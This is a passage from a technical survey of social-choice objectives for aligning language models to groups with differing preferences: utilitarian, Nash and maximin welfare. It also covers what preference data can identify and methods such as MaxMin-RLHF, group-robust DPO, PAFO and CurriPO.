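| Nash | 0%, 57%, 43% | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Maximin | 3%, 10%, 87% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

### The argument for adding up utilities

The utilitarian objective counts a gain the same whoever receives it. The best-known argument for it is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility, as do the preferences of whoever decides for the group. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

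The proof starts from the last assumption, which makes the group's value for a gamble depend only on the list of everyone's expected utilities. Under the expected-utility axioms, the group and each individual value an even gamble between two outcomes halfway between their values for those outcomes. More generally, the group's value for any weighted average of two lists must be the same weighted average of its values for the lists. Only a linear function does that, so the group's value must be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. The theorem suits AI training well because a policy that gives each response a probability is a gamble.

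Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to Harsanyi's assumption about the group. Suppose two people want something that only one of them can have, and it would be equally good to give it to either. Harsanyi's axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to the first person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. Nash welfare, applied to expected utilities, is also higher for the coin toss (0.5) than for handing it over (0). A defender of Harsanyi can reply that one person ends up with nothing in either case. For a chatbot, Diamond's view is more convincing when someone asks hundreds of questions, because their experience will be close to the average of the mixture. It is less convincing when someone asks a single question about a medical emergency, because they get only one response.

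Amartya Sen questioned whether the utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem measure welfare. They describe how people choose between gambles, which may not be the same as how well off people are. If a cautious person treats a benefit of size $b$ as worth $\sqrt{b}$ when gambling, then adding up these values gives priority to people with smaller benefits. So the theorem doesn't establish that a group should maximise total benefit. The scores fitted in preference training are even further from measuring welfare, because annotators compare responses, not gambles, and the scale of the scores comes from how consistently people choose.

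The theorem also does not determine the weights. It allows one group's utility to count ten times as much as another's, so equal weights need a separate justification.

### Giving priority to the worst off

The usual philosophical source for maximin is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, since they might end up in it and had no basis for estimating the odds. Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment, but gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, which leads the chooser to maximize average welfare.

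Rawls wrote about basic institutions and people's prospects over a whole life. A chatbot's answer to one question matters much less, and someone it serves badly may do well elsewhere. His argument applies more directly to a system that allocates organs or welfare payments.

The main objection to maximin is how much everyone else can lose. If the example also included a response D, worth 1.0 to groups 1 and 2 and 0.49 to group 3, maximin would still choose C because its lowest utility is 0.50. Four fifths of the population would lose half the utility scale to raise the lowest utility by 0.01. Maximin would choose C even if group 3 were one person in a million. Harsanyi made this kind of objection in 1975, arguing that maximin would let tiny benefits for the worst off outweigh any loss to others who remained better off.

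Leximin, a common refinement of maximin, compares the second-lowest utilities when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. It breaks ties sensibly but would still choose C over D. Training for maximin is also difficult in practice, because an error in estimating one group's utility can determine the whole result.

### Balance and the problem of zero

Nash welfare is a compromise that takes everyone into account but gives more weight to those who have little. It counts the same percentage change in utility equally for everyone. Switching from the Nash policy in the table above to always choosing B would raise group 1's utility by 14 per cent and group 2's by 24 per cent, but lower group 3's by 68 per cent. Weighted by population, these changes cancel out exactly. No other policy offers a positive average percentage gain over the Nash policy.

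Comparing utilities by percentage makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero point. Adding 0.03 to every utility in the example makes B the Nash choice among the single responses, even though the differences between responses stay the same. The utilitarian and maximin choices don't change.

When John Nash derived the product in 1950, he was studying bargaining, where zero was naturally what each side would get if they failed to agree. Preference training has no obvious zero point. If the developer sets zero at each group's worst response, B wins, because C is the worst response for group 1 and its product is therefore zero. If zero is what each group gets from a reference policy that mixes the three responses evenly, no response makes every group better off, and the product no longer gives a sensible ranking. Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to each utility before applying the formula,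 and the same adjustment would make B win easily in the running example.

A utility of exactly zero for any group also makes the overall score zero, however small the group. A scores 0 because group 3 gets nothing from it.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose the developer measured group 3's utilities on a scale three times as large, so that A, B and C are worth 0, 0.3 and 1.8 to its members. The averages become 0.60, 0.67 and 0.76, and the utilitarian choice changes from B to C. The new scale multiplies every weighted product by the same number, $3^{0.2} \approx 1.25$, so Nash welfare is still highest for C. C is also still the maximin choice, but at ten times the original scale the maximin choice would be B, because its lowest utility would then be group 1's 0.7.

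Each objective therefore requires a different kind of comparison between people:

| Objective | What must be comparable | What can change for one person alone |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The size of a gain or loss | Their zero |
| Nash | Nothing, but each person needs a meaningful zero | Their unit |
| Maximin | How well off people are | Nothing |

Other values of $\alpha$ require both a meaningful zero and a common unit. Without any such comparison between people's utilities, a developer has only rankings, and Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who showed that a utilitarian rule becomes possible once utilities are comparable to some degree.

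One common solution is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst response is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. In the example, the averages become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.31 for C, so the utilitarian choice is now A. Group 1's original utilities ranged only from 0.5 to 1.0, and stretching them doubles the weight of its preference for A. Rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake in every question, which is not true in the Pell Grant example.

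Comparisons alone cannot show whether a person has strong preferences or just answers consistently without an outside assumption, such as an equal $\beta$ for everyone. Choices of any kind also cannot show how well off someone is overall, because if every response were worth 10 more to one person, that person would still choose the same ones. Maximin and Nash welfare therefore always depend on a convention about levels that does not come from the choices.

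### What one answer per person can show

Even with such a convention, the usual data contain too little information for two of the three objectives. For example, responses might differ in detail and warmth, with a plain response worth 2 to everyone. In one population, half the people gain 1 from each extra unit of detail, the other half lose 1, and nobody cares about warmth. In a second population, people are split over warmth in the same way, and nobody cares about detail.

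Suppose a detailed response is worth 3 to half of one population and 1 to the rest, while a warm response is worth 2 to everyone. In a second population, the values of the two responses are swapped. If each person compares two responses once, and anyone who is indifferent chooses at random, every comparison splits 50 to 50 in both populations. Nash welfare and maximin favour the warm response in the first population and the detailed one in the second. Since the data are identical, no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

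*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to prove that one comparison per person cannot reveal how widely utilities vary. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method that minimises a sum of losses over comparisons can reliably estimate the variance of annotators' utility differences without information about the annotators.

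The average is a more complicated case. As described earlier, pooled comparisons do not generally reveal it, yet Ge and colleagues proved that one comparison per person is enough. In their model, utilities are linear in the features, and each person has their own list of weights $\theta$. The developer asks each person about a difference in features in a random direction $q$. If $Q(q)$ is the share of people who prefer more of $q$, the average weights are

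$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\, q\big],$$

where $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on the number of features $d$ (with two features, it is $1/\pi$). The directions that a person accepts lie evenly around their own $\theta$, so averaging them gives a list that points the same way.

The result assumes that every person's $\theta$ has the same length, so people can care about different things, but nobody can care more than anyone else overall. In the earlier one-feature case, this kind of scaling reversed the result in the majority's favour. The theorem recovers the average only by ruling out differences in intensity. It also assumes that the developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, which is hard for text.

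### What more informative answers add

Two comparisons per person would distinguish the two populations above. Each person would say whether they prefer a detailed response to a plain one, and then whether they prefer a very detailed response to a plain one. In the first population, each person's two answers always match. In the second, they match only half the time, because nobody cares about detail and people choose at random.

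Ge and colleagues proved that, in their model, two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of preferences. A developer could then calculate any of the objectives, though Nash welfare requires strictly positive utilities. They also consider a simpler way to account for inequality, by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.28 for B and 0.04 for C, so C wins once the multiple exceeds about 0.46. But this formula can penalise improvements that harm nobody. If everyone starts at 0.5 and a fifth of people rise to 0.9, the average increases by 0.08 and the standard deviation by 0.16, so with a multiple of 1 the score falls by 0.08.

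Instead of asking each person for two comparisons, the developer can ask one question: whether they strongly prefer one response to the other. Ge and colleagues proved that the answers also identify the whole distribution, for almost every definition of "strongly". Many preference datasets already record how strong each preference is. But the proof assumes that everyone uses the same threshold for "strongly". If thresholds differ, a person who uses strong words freely will seem to care more than someone who doesn't.

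If people differ in intensity and their choices are noisy, repeated answers to the same question can help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many a developer needs to rank options by average utility. They assume that $\beta$ is known and the same for everyone, but do not restrict how utilities vary between people or tasks, except that they lie between 0 and 1. If someone picks an option $W$ times out of $n$, one of their methods estimates the utility difference as

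$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W - H_{n-W}\big), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

The error in this estimate shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, so the number of repetitions needed increases only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility that the developer wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao proved that no method can improve on this rate. Averaging standard estimates clipped to the possible range needs repetitions in proportion to at least $1/\Delta^2$, because clipping introduces a bias that adding more people does not remove.

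The formula can still require many answers from each person. In the one-feature case, where the true average is negative, it gives an average of $+0.17$ with one answer per person and does not turn negative until each person has answered 39 times. The proof also assumes, as Saravanan and colleagues' did, that people do not simply repeat an answer they remember. Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods varies the number of repetitions at random and gives more weight to the rare long sequences. On average it needs only a constant number of answers per person for each question, though some people must still answer many times. Existing datasets have far fewer repeated answers than these methods need. In one early dataset from Chatbot Arena, 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

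Asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals how their tastes are correlated. Suppose people split evenly between each pair of the three. If their tastes for the three are unrelated, each response is the favourite of a third of them. If each person likes the first two almost equally, the third is the favourite of half, and the first two share the rest. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that three-way choices identify the averages and correlations of utilities, which pairwise choices cannot do. The proof assumes that utilities are normally distributed across people, which would fit a population with two opposed camps poorly. It also leaves undetermined the overall scale of utilities and anything that raises or lowers all of one person's utilities together.

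Response times require no extra questions. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, $b$ for one response or $-b$ for the other. The evidence drifts at a rate $v$, the person's utility difference. The probability of choosing the first response is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the average decision time is

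$$\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv),$$

which is shorter when the preference is stronger. With $b = 0.5$, members of the minority in the one-feature case, at $v = -5$, decide in less than half the time that the majority takes at $v = 1$. Echenique and colleagues found a weight for each response time such that the average of choice times weight equals the average utility difference. This works even if each anonymous person answers only once. The method estimates $b$ from the same data, mostly from the fastest answers.

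The theory assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which makes their utilities comparable. This assumption is doubtful for annotators reading long responses, since a slow reader would look like someone with weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjusting for reading time and differing thresholds.

The response-time method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The target was the average of parameters fitted to each participant separately. With up to 5,000 anonymous choices, the method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with this target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the ordinary pooled fit (1 would mean the parameters point in exactly the same direction). The improvement is consistent, but the ordinary fit was already very close, so this dataset gives little idea of how much response times would help where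 people disagree sharply. Standard datasets for training language models do not record response times.

### Systems with an explicit objective

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) presented an early system that made the objective explicit. They collected people's written opinions on political and moral questions and trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to write statements that a whole group might endorse. A reward model predicted how much each member would like each candidate statement. A welfare function from the family above then combined these predictions into a score for each statement, and the system chose the statement with the highest score.

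Participants preferred these statements to those of a language model that was only prompted more than 70 per cent of the time, and to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65 per cent of the time. The system also did better than a fine-tuned version without the final ranking step. When the team secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the statements reflected individual views and were not just agreeable. However, most of this evidence concerns modelling individuals separately and is less useful for choosing a welfare function.

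*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that predicts how each person would rank the statements and combines the rankings with a voting rule. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Using rankings avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, but it discards how strongly each person is predicted to prefer one statement to another.

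In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) developed theory for training with the utilitarian objective, Nash welfare and leximin. Their method learns a separate reward for each party but assumes that the rewards share a common structure, so one party's data help estimate another's. They proved bounds on how much data each objective requires and found that learning several parties' preferences takes more data than learning one party's. These results are mathematical guarantees that hold under the model's assumptions and don't measure how satisfied people were.

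Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also learn individual rewards first. They combine them with a different family, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa} \log \sum_g s_g\, e^{\kappa r_g}.$$

The formula approaches the average as $\kappa$ approaches zero, and the minimum as $\kappa$ falls towards minus infinity. In the running example, the choice changes from B to C at a $\kappa$ of about $-2.4$. The formula suits reward models better than Nash welfare does, because it allows negative scores and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the choice. But it requires a common unit and a convention for each person's zero. Park and colleagues proved bounds on the data needed for this approach too.

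Ding and colleagues proved that maximising the average can leave one group below a minimum standard even when every group's standard could be met at once. Maximising a weighted average can meet all the standards if the group weights are suitable. If only one allocation is best for the worst-off person, a large enough $\alpha$ leads to that maximin allocation regardless of the weights. A developer who wants to favour a particular group and also protect whoever is worst off therefore has to choose the weights and $\alpha$ together.

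## Training for the group served worst

Under maximin, the group that training tries to help can change, because helping the worst-off group can make another group the worst off. Suppose training in the running example starts with a policy that always gives B. Group 3 has a utility of only 0.1, so the first updates make C more common. Once C passes about 86 per cent, group 1 has the lowest utility and the updates make A more common, though too much of A would hurt group 2. Training settles at 3 per cent A, 10 per cent B and 87 per cent C, where every group has a utility of 0.533.

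Always giving C guarantees every group at least 0.5, and randomising raises that minimum to 0.533. The gain goes to groups 1 and 2, who make up 80 per cent of the population, so the worst-off group need not be a minority.

The result also corresponds to a set of group weights. If groups 1, 2 and 3 count for 50, 17 and 33 per cent, instead of their population shares of 55, 25 and 20, all three responses have the same weighted average, 0.533. Training for the worst-off group amounts to searching for such weights while the policy changes. The practical difficulties are finding the groups, estimating their rewards and improving the rewards that lag, and Rawls's argument for maximin doesn't help with these.

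### Clustering annotators and training for the lowest reward

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned the objective into a training procedure for language models. The procedure first has to find the groups, since datasets rarely label them. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. A method called expectation-maximisation then alternates between two steps. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes all of that person's choices most probable, then refits each model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

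Working out which reward model fits a person takes several comparisons linked to that person. Suppose two reward models always make opposite predictions, each with 70 per cent confidence. A single choice favours the model that predicted it by only 2.3 to 1. If the first model correctly predicts seven of a person's ten choices and the second predicts the other three, the ten choices together favour the first by about 30 to 1.

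The policy then maximises

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$. At each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and makes one reinforcement learning update for that group alone.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. These preferences are easy to reconcile because a review can be both positive and short. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones.

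The larger tests used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with contrasting preferences. After four rounds, the clustering had put every simulated user in the right group. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained pooled reward models on data from two groups, mixed in increasingly unequal proportions. The last column below is the average of the two groups' accuracies, weighted by group size.

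| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

At 10:1, the pooled model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin flip would. A developer who tracked only average accuracy on data with the same mixture would miss this, because the average is 0.689, slightly better than at 1:1.

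After policy training on this dataset, the MaxMin model beat the original Tulu model 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standards and 60.0 per cent by the other's. The pooled model at 10:1 won 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. Part of that difference comes from the data, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe clustering an even mixture of users. The pooled model at 1:1 is therefore a fairer comparison, and it scored 56.0 and 52.0 per cent. On the two other datasets, balancing the groups was enough to recover 70 to 80 per cent of MaxMin's advantage for the minority. GPT-4 judged only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but MaxMin had the best result for the minority in all three datasets.

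### What the impossibility theorem proves

Chakraborty and colleagues also present a theorem on the "impossibility" of aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward. It builds on a lower bound for linear reward models. If $\theta$ is the pooled fit and $\theta_g$ the fit to group $g$ alone, then

$$\|\theta - \theta_g\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-s_g)}{4D}.$$

Here $s_g$ is the group's share of the feedback, and $D$ limits the size of the features. $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is, as the amount by which group $g$'s choices lie further from those of some reference group than any remaining group's choices do. So the pooled reward must be wrong for a distinctive group, and the bound on this error grows as the group's share shrinks. The theorem then uses the error to derive a lower bound on the reward the group loses after policy training.

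A group's loss is measured against a policy made for that group alone, and any single policy falls short of that standard when groups want different things. In the running example, ignoring the KL penalty, always giving B leaves the three groups 0.3, 0 and 0.5 below their favourite responses. The maximin policy leaves them 0.47, 0.37 and 0.07 below, so by the theorem's measure it is worse than B for two of the three groups. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer maximin to any other compromise.

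The proof also doesn't show that one reward function is too few. The formula for the optimal policy can be inverted, as in DPO, so any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for some single reward function. With an even reference policy and $\lambda = 0.1$, scores of 0 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.35 for C produce exactly the maximin mixture. The problem comes from fitting that one reward to pooled comparisons. The proof also assumes that the pooled model can reproduce the average choice probabilities exactly, which no set of scores can do in the running example.

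### Raising the weight of groups with high loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO, without separate reward models. Recall that pooled training weights each group's average loss $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_g$ by its share of the comparisons. Their method minimises the largest of these losses instead:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \bar{\mathcal{L}}_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_{w}\; \sum_g w_g\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_g(\pi),$$

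where the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Training becomes a game in which the policy lowers the weighted loss while the weights shift towards whichever group has the highest. After drawing a comparison with loss $\ell$ from group $g$, the algorithm updates

$$w_g \leftarrow w_g\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\ell\,N/n_g\big)$$

and rescales the weights. The step size is $\eta$, and the factor $N/n_g$ makes up for small groups being drawn less often. If one group's loss stays at 0.7 and another's at 0.4, then at $\eta = 0.01$ the first group's relative weight grows about twentyfold in 1,000 steps. Ramesh and colleagues proved that the average of the parameters over $T$ steps comes within an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the best worst-group loss when the loss is convex, as it is when training changes only a model's last layer.

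In tests on synthetic data, the method had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary training and weighting by group size. Weighting by group size cannot help when one group's preferences are harder to learn. The team then trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The method gave more weight to the two countries whose answers the model initially predicted worst, and the gap between the best and worst countries narrowed. But the training data treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so it left out the preferences of dissenting minorities within each country.

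The prompt also told the model which group it was answering, so one set of parameters could give an Egyptian and a Japanese user different responses, and the countries competed only for the model's capacity. If the prompt left out the group, and two groups leaned opposite ways on a single pair of responses, scoring either response higher would push one group's loss above 0.69, the loss at equal scores. The best fit would then score both responses equally, whatever the groups' sizes.

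A high loss can also mean that a group answers carelessly. If people choose at random, their average loss is at least 0.69, and it equals 0.69 only if the model gives both options in every pair the same score. If the prompt does not name the group, one such group is enough that the optimal model is one that has learned nothing. If the prompt does name the group, the careless group's loss is still the highest, so training keeps giving that group weight that would do more good elsewhere. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable on its own data would avoid this, but that lowest loss is hard to estimate for a small group.

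### Too few comparisons from the minority

MaxMin-RLHF fits each reward model only to its own group's data, so it may have the least data on the group it is meant to help most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin needed a minority share of about 20 per cent to bring the two groups near parity.

Their remedy is to learn some of the structure from everyone. They write each group's parameters as

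$$\theta_g = M v_g,$$

where the columns of the matrix $M$ represent traits that people in all groups may care about, such as brevity, and $v_g$ contains the group's weights on those traits. All annotators' data help to estimate $M$, and policy training then follows the maximin objective as before. Park and colleagues had already proposed learning a common representation in 2024 for the same reason.

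In the new tests, the majority preferred short film reviews, while the minority weighted positivity at 70 per cent and brevity at 30 per cent. In a second task, on school mathematics, the majority mostly wanted brief solutions and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

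| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is tiny. On mathematics, MaxMin does better than sharing once the minority reaches 15 per cent, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own does better without a structure shaped mainly by the majority. But MaxMin also does worse on mathematics with a 5 per cent minority than with a 1 per cent minority, so some of the differences may be due to random variation between training runs.

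For every group, Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This seems too optimistic, because a group's weights $v_g$ can be learned only from its own comparisons, and a group with no data has none.

They also analysed how much extra data maximin needs to identify the worst-off group. In their result, this amount grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap requires 16 times as much extra data. They measure the gap by how widely each group's ideal policy spreads its probability, and take the group with the most spread-out policy to be the worst off. That cannot be right in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes how well off it appears but not its ideal policy. The exact rate is therefore doubtful, though telling nearly equal groups apart plausibly does take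 a lot of data.

### When groups pull in opposite directions

Each group's data give a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would help that group most. Training on the pooled data follows the weighted average of these gradients, so a step that helps the majority can harm the minority if their gradients conflict.

The earlier example with detail and warmth shows how this happens. Two thirds of people value detail at 1 per unit and warmth at 2, while the remaining third value them at −1 and 0. If we adjust the response's features directly, the two groups' gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Their population average is $(0.33, 1.33)$, which adds detail and so harms the minority. Weighting the majority by one quarter and the minority by three quarters instead gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$. This step removes some detail, adds warmth and raises both groups' utility by the same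 amount.

Those weights come from a general method, which looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{w}\;\Big\|\sum_g w_g\,\nabla U_g\Big\|^2, \qquad w_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

A small enough step along the shortest average improves every group, unless that average is zero, in which case no direction improves every group at once. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps at least one group and harms none.

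Solving this problem at every training step takes a lot of computation for a language model, so *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) approximates it. Its reward model receives a code for each user and examples of that user's past choices. The method first trains this model on everyone's data, then trains a separate copy further on each minority group's data to produce a specialist for that group. A single student model, which starts as a copy of one minority specialist, then learns from the original choices and from the score differences that the relevant specialist assigns. A group has more influence on the student's training when the student lags behind that group's specialist. The student needs no group labels after training.

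The team tested PAFO on two benchmarks. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15 per cent of users whose preferences were least widely shared. In DSP, each of three minority types made up 5 per cent of users. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
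| Pooled | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| With user information | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Same, minority upweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from giving the model information about the user. PAFO adds about 5 points for the minority on each benchmark, and beats simple upweighting by less than 2 points. On DSP, the groups conflict so sharply that a model specialised for the minority predicts the majority's choices no better than chance. PAFO also improved on the model with user information when the minority cut-off was 10 or 20 per cent.

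Pareto improvements are available here because the model can score the same response differently for different users. They are no longer available once everyone must share one response. In the running example, every mixture of A, B and C has the same average across the groups when they are weighted 50, 17 and 33 per cent, so any change that helps one group must hurt another. A method that accepts only Pareto improvements would therefore leave the policy where it started, even if that policy always gave A and left group 3 with nothing.

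Keeping the groups' reward models separate also prevents conflict during reward learning. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this with 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. They clustered the raters by their chosen responses and fitted one simple model to each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent overall, and from 40.3 to 73.1 per cent for the group that the pooled model served worst. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. These gains came even though the clusters matched the true groups only moderately well, which is encouraging because real clusters will be imperfect too.

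Gopinadh and colleagues' experiment shows that averaging incompatible tastes can make a pooled model fail even when the groups are the same size. They blame the failure on majority dominance, but their three groups had 20 raters each. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, likewise found that separate reward models fit groups of workers better. Neither experiment establishes how a single policy should use the separate rewards.

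### Rewards that are hard to optimise

Even an accurate reward model may not be enough to serve a user well. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, studied simulated robots whose users wanted them to move at particular speeds, in some cases with a particular height or energy use. Each user's reward model agreed with at least 90 per cent of that user's true preferences on held-out comparisons. Yet for users who wanted high speeds, training from the usual starting point barely progressed. Eight times as much training left satisfaction with one fast target at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

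The CurriPO method trains on easier users first and uses the resulting policies as starting points for harder ones. It saves every policy it trains and measures how well each one would serve each user. A user is eligible for the next round of training if some saved policy already reaches the 60th percentile of a pool of sample behaviours for that user. CurriPO picks the worst-served eligible user and continues training from the saved policy that suits that user best. After training, each user gets the saved policy that their own reward model rates highest.

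With 100 users and a single preferred speed, CurriPO raised users' average satisfaction with a running robot called HalfCheetah to 0.51, from 0.35 under separate training. It took 1.6 hours to train instead of 22. Across all settings, including those with noisy labels, satisfaction with CurriPO was 1.2 to 2.1 times as high as with the best alternative.

MaxMin's loop always trains for the worst-off group, so it could spend all of its training on a reward it cannot yet improve. CurriPO postpones such users, and performance dropped substantially when Kim and Choi removed its 60th-percentile rule. The comparison is limited because CurriPO produces a collection of policies rather than a single one, and its users were computer programs. It is an open question whether learning some preferences first would also help language models learn harder ones.

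### What decides which group is worst off

Maximin depends on the level of each group's rewards, which cannot be inferred from comparisons. In the running example, adding 0.5 to all of group 3's utilities would leave its comparisons unchanged but switch the best single response from C to B. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and avoid it by assuming a restricted form for the rewards, which in effect sets the levels by convention.

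Rescaling each group's rewards does not remove the difficulty. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) score each output relative to the past mean and spread of rewards for the user's group. A reward of 0.4 then counts as a success for a group that averages 0.3 and as a failure for one that averages 0.8. This gives hard-to-please groups a useful training signal, and it raised accuracy in predicting a user's next film from 63.8 to 65.8 per cent. But it sets every group's past average to zero, which erases the differences in average reward that maximin needs to identify the group served worst.

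Estimation error distorts the lowest group utility more than the average across groups. Suppose five groups all have a true utility of 0.5 and the developer estimates each with a standard error of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.38 on average, so training will prioritize a group that looks worse served only because of noise. With 20 groups, the lowest estimate falls to about 0.31. Dividing people more finely makes this worse, because there are more groups and each has less data.

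Dividing people into too few groups hides those maximin is supposed to protect. If a clustering algorithm merged groups 2 and 3, the merged group would get an average of 0.54 from B, and B would beat C under maximin even though group 3 would still get only 0.1. Wang and colleagues got a higher average reward with ten clusters than with one, but this does not show that the clusters identify who is worst off.

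### What everyone else gives up

When the maximin mixture replaces B in the running example, groups 1 and 2 together lose about 2.1 units of utility, weighted by population, for every unit group 3 gains. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the MaxMin model's win rate for the majority was at most about 1 point below the best pooled model's. Those tests measured improvement over an untuned starting model, which left both groups plenty of room to gain.

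Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise for developers who find that optimizing only for the worst-served group raises the average loss too much. It gives the worst group's loss a weight of $\chi$ and the average loss a weight of $1-\chi$. When the same formula is applied to utilities in the running example, the best policy changes abruptly as $\chi$ rises. Below $\chi = 0.18$, it always gives B. Just above 0.18, it gives B 14 per cent of the time and C the other 86 per cent. From one third upwards, it is the full maximin mixture.

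A parity constraint instead limits the gap between groups, though a developer could satisfy it by making the better-off groups worse off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) concerns another approach, which limits how much utility each group can lose relative to what was achievable.

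## Majority and proportional objectives

The welfare objectives in the last two sections need utilities, which a developer can infer from comparisons only under strong assumptions. A developer can instead choose an objective that depends only on votes. Majority rule selects a response that wins every head-to-head vote, while a proportional rule gives a fifth of the population about a fifth of the influence.

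### When majorities form a cycle

Majority rule does not always give an answer. Suppose that 40 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, 30 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 30 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 70 per cent prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever response a chatbot gives, a majority would rather have a different one.

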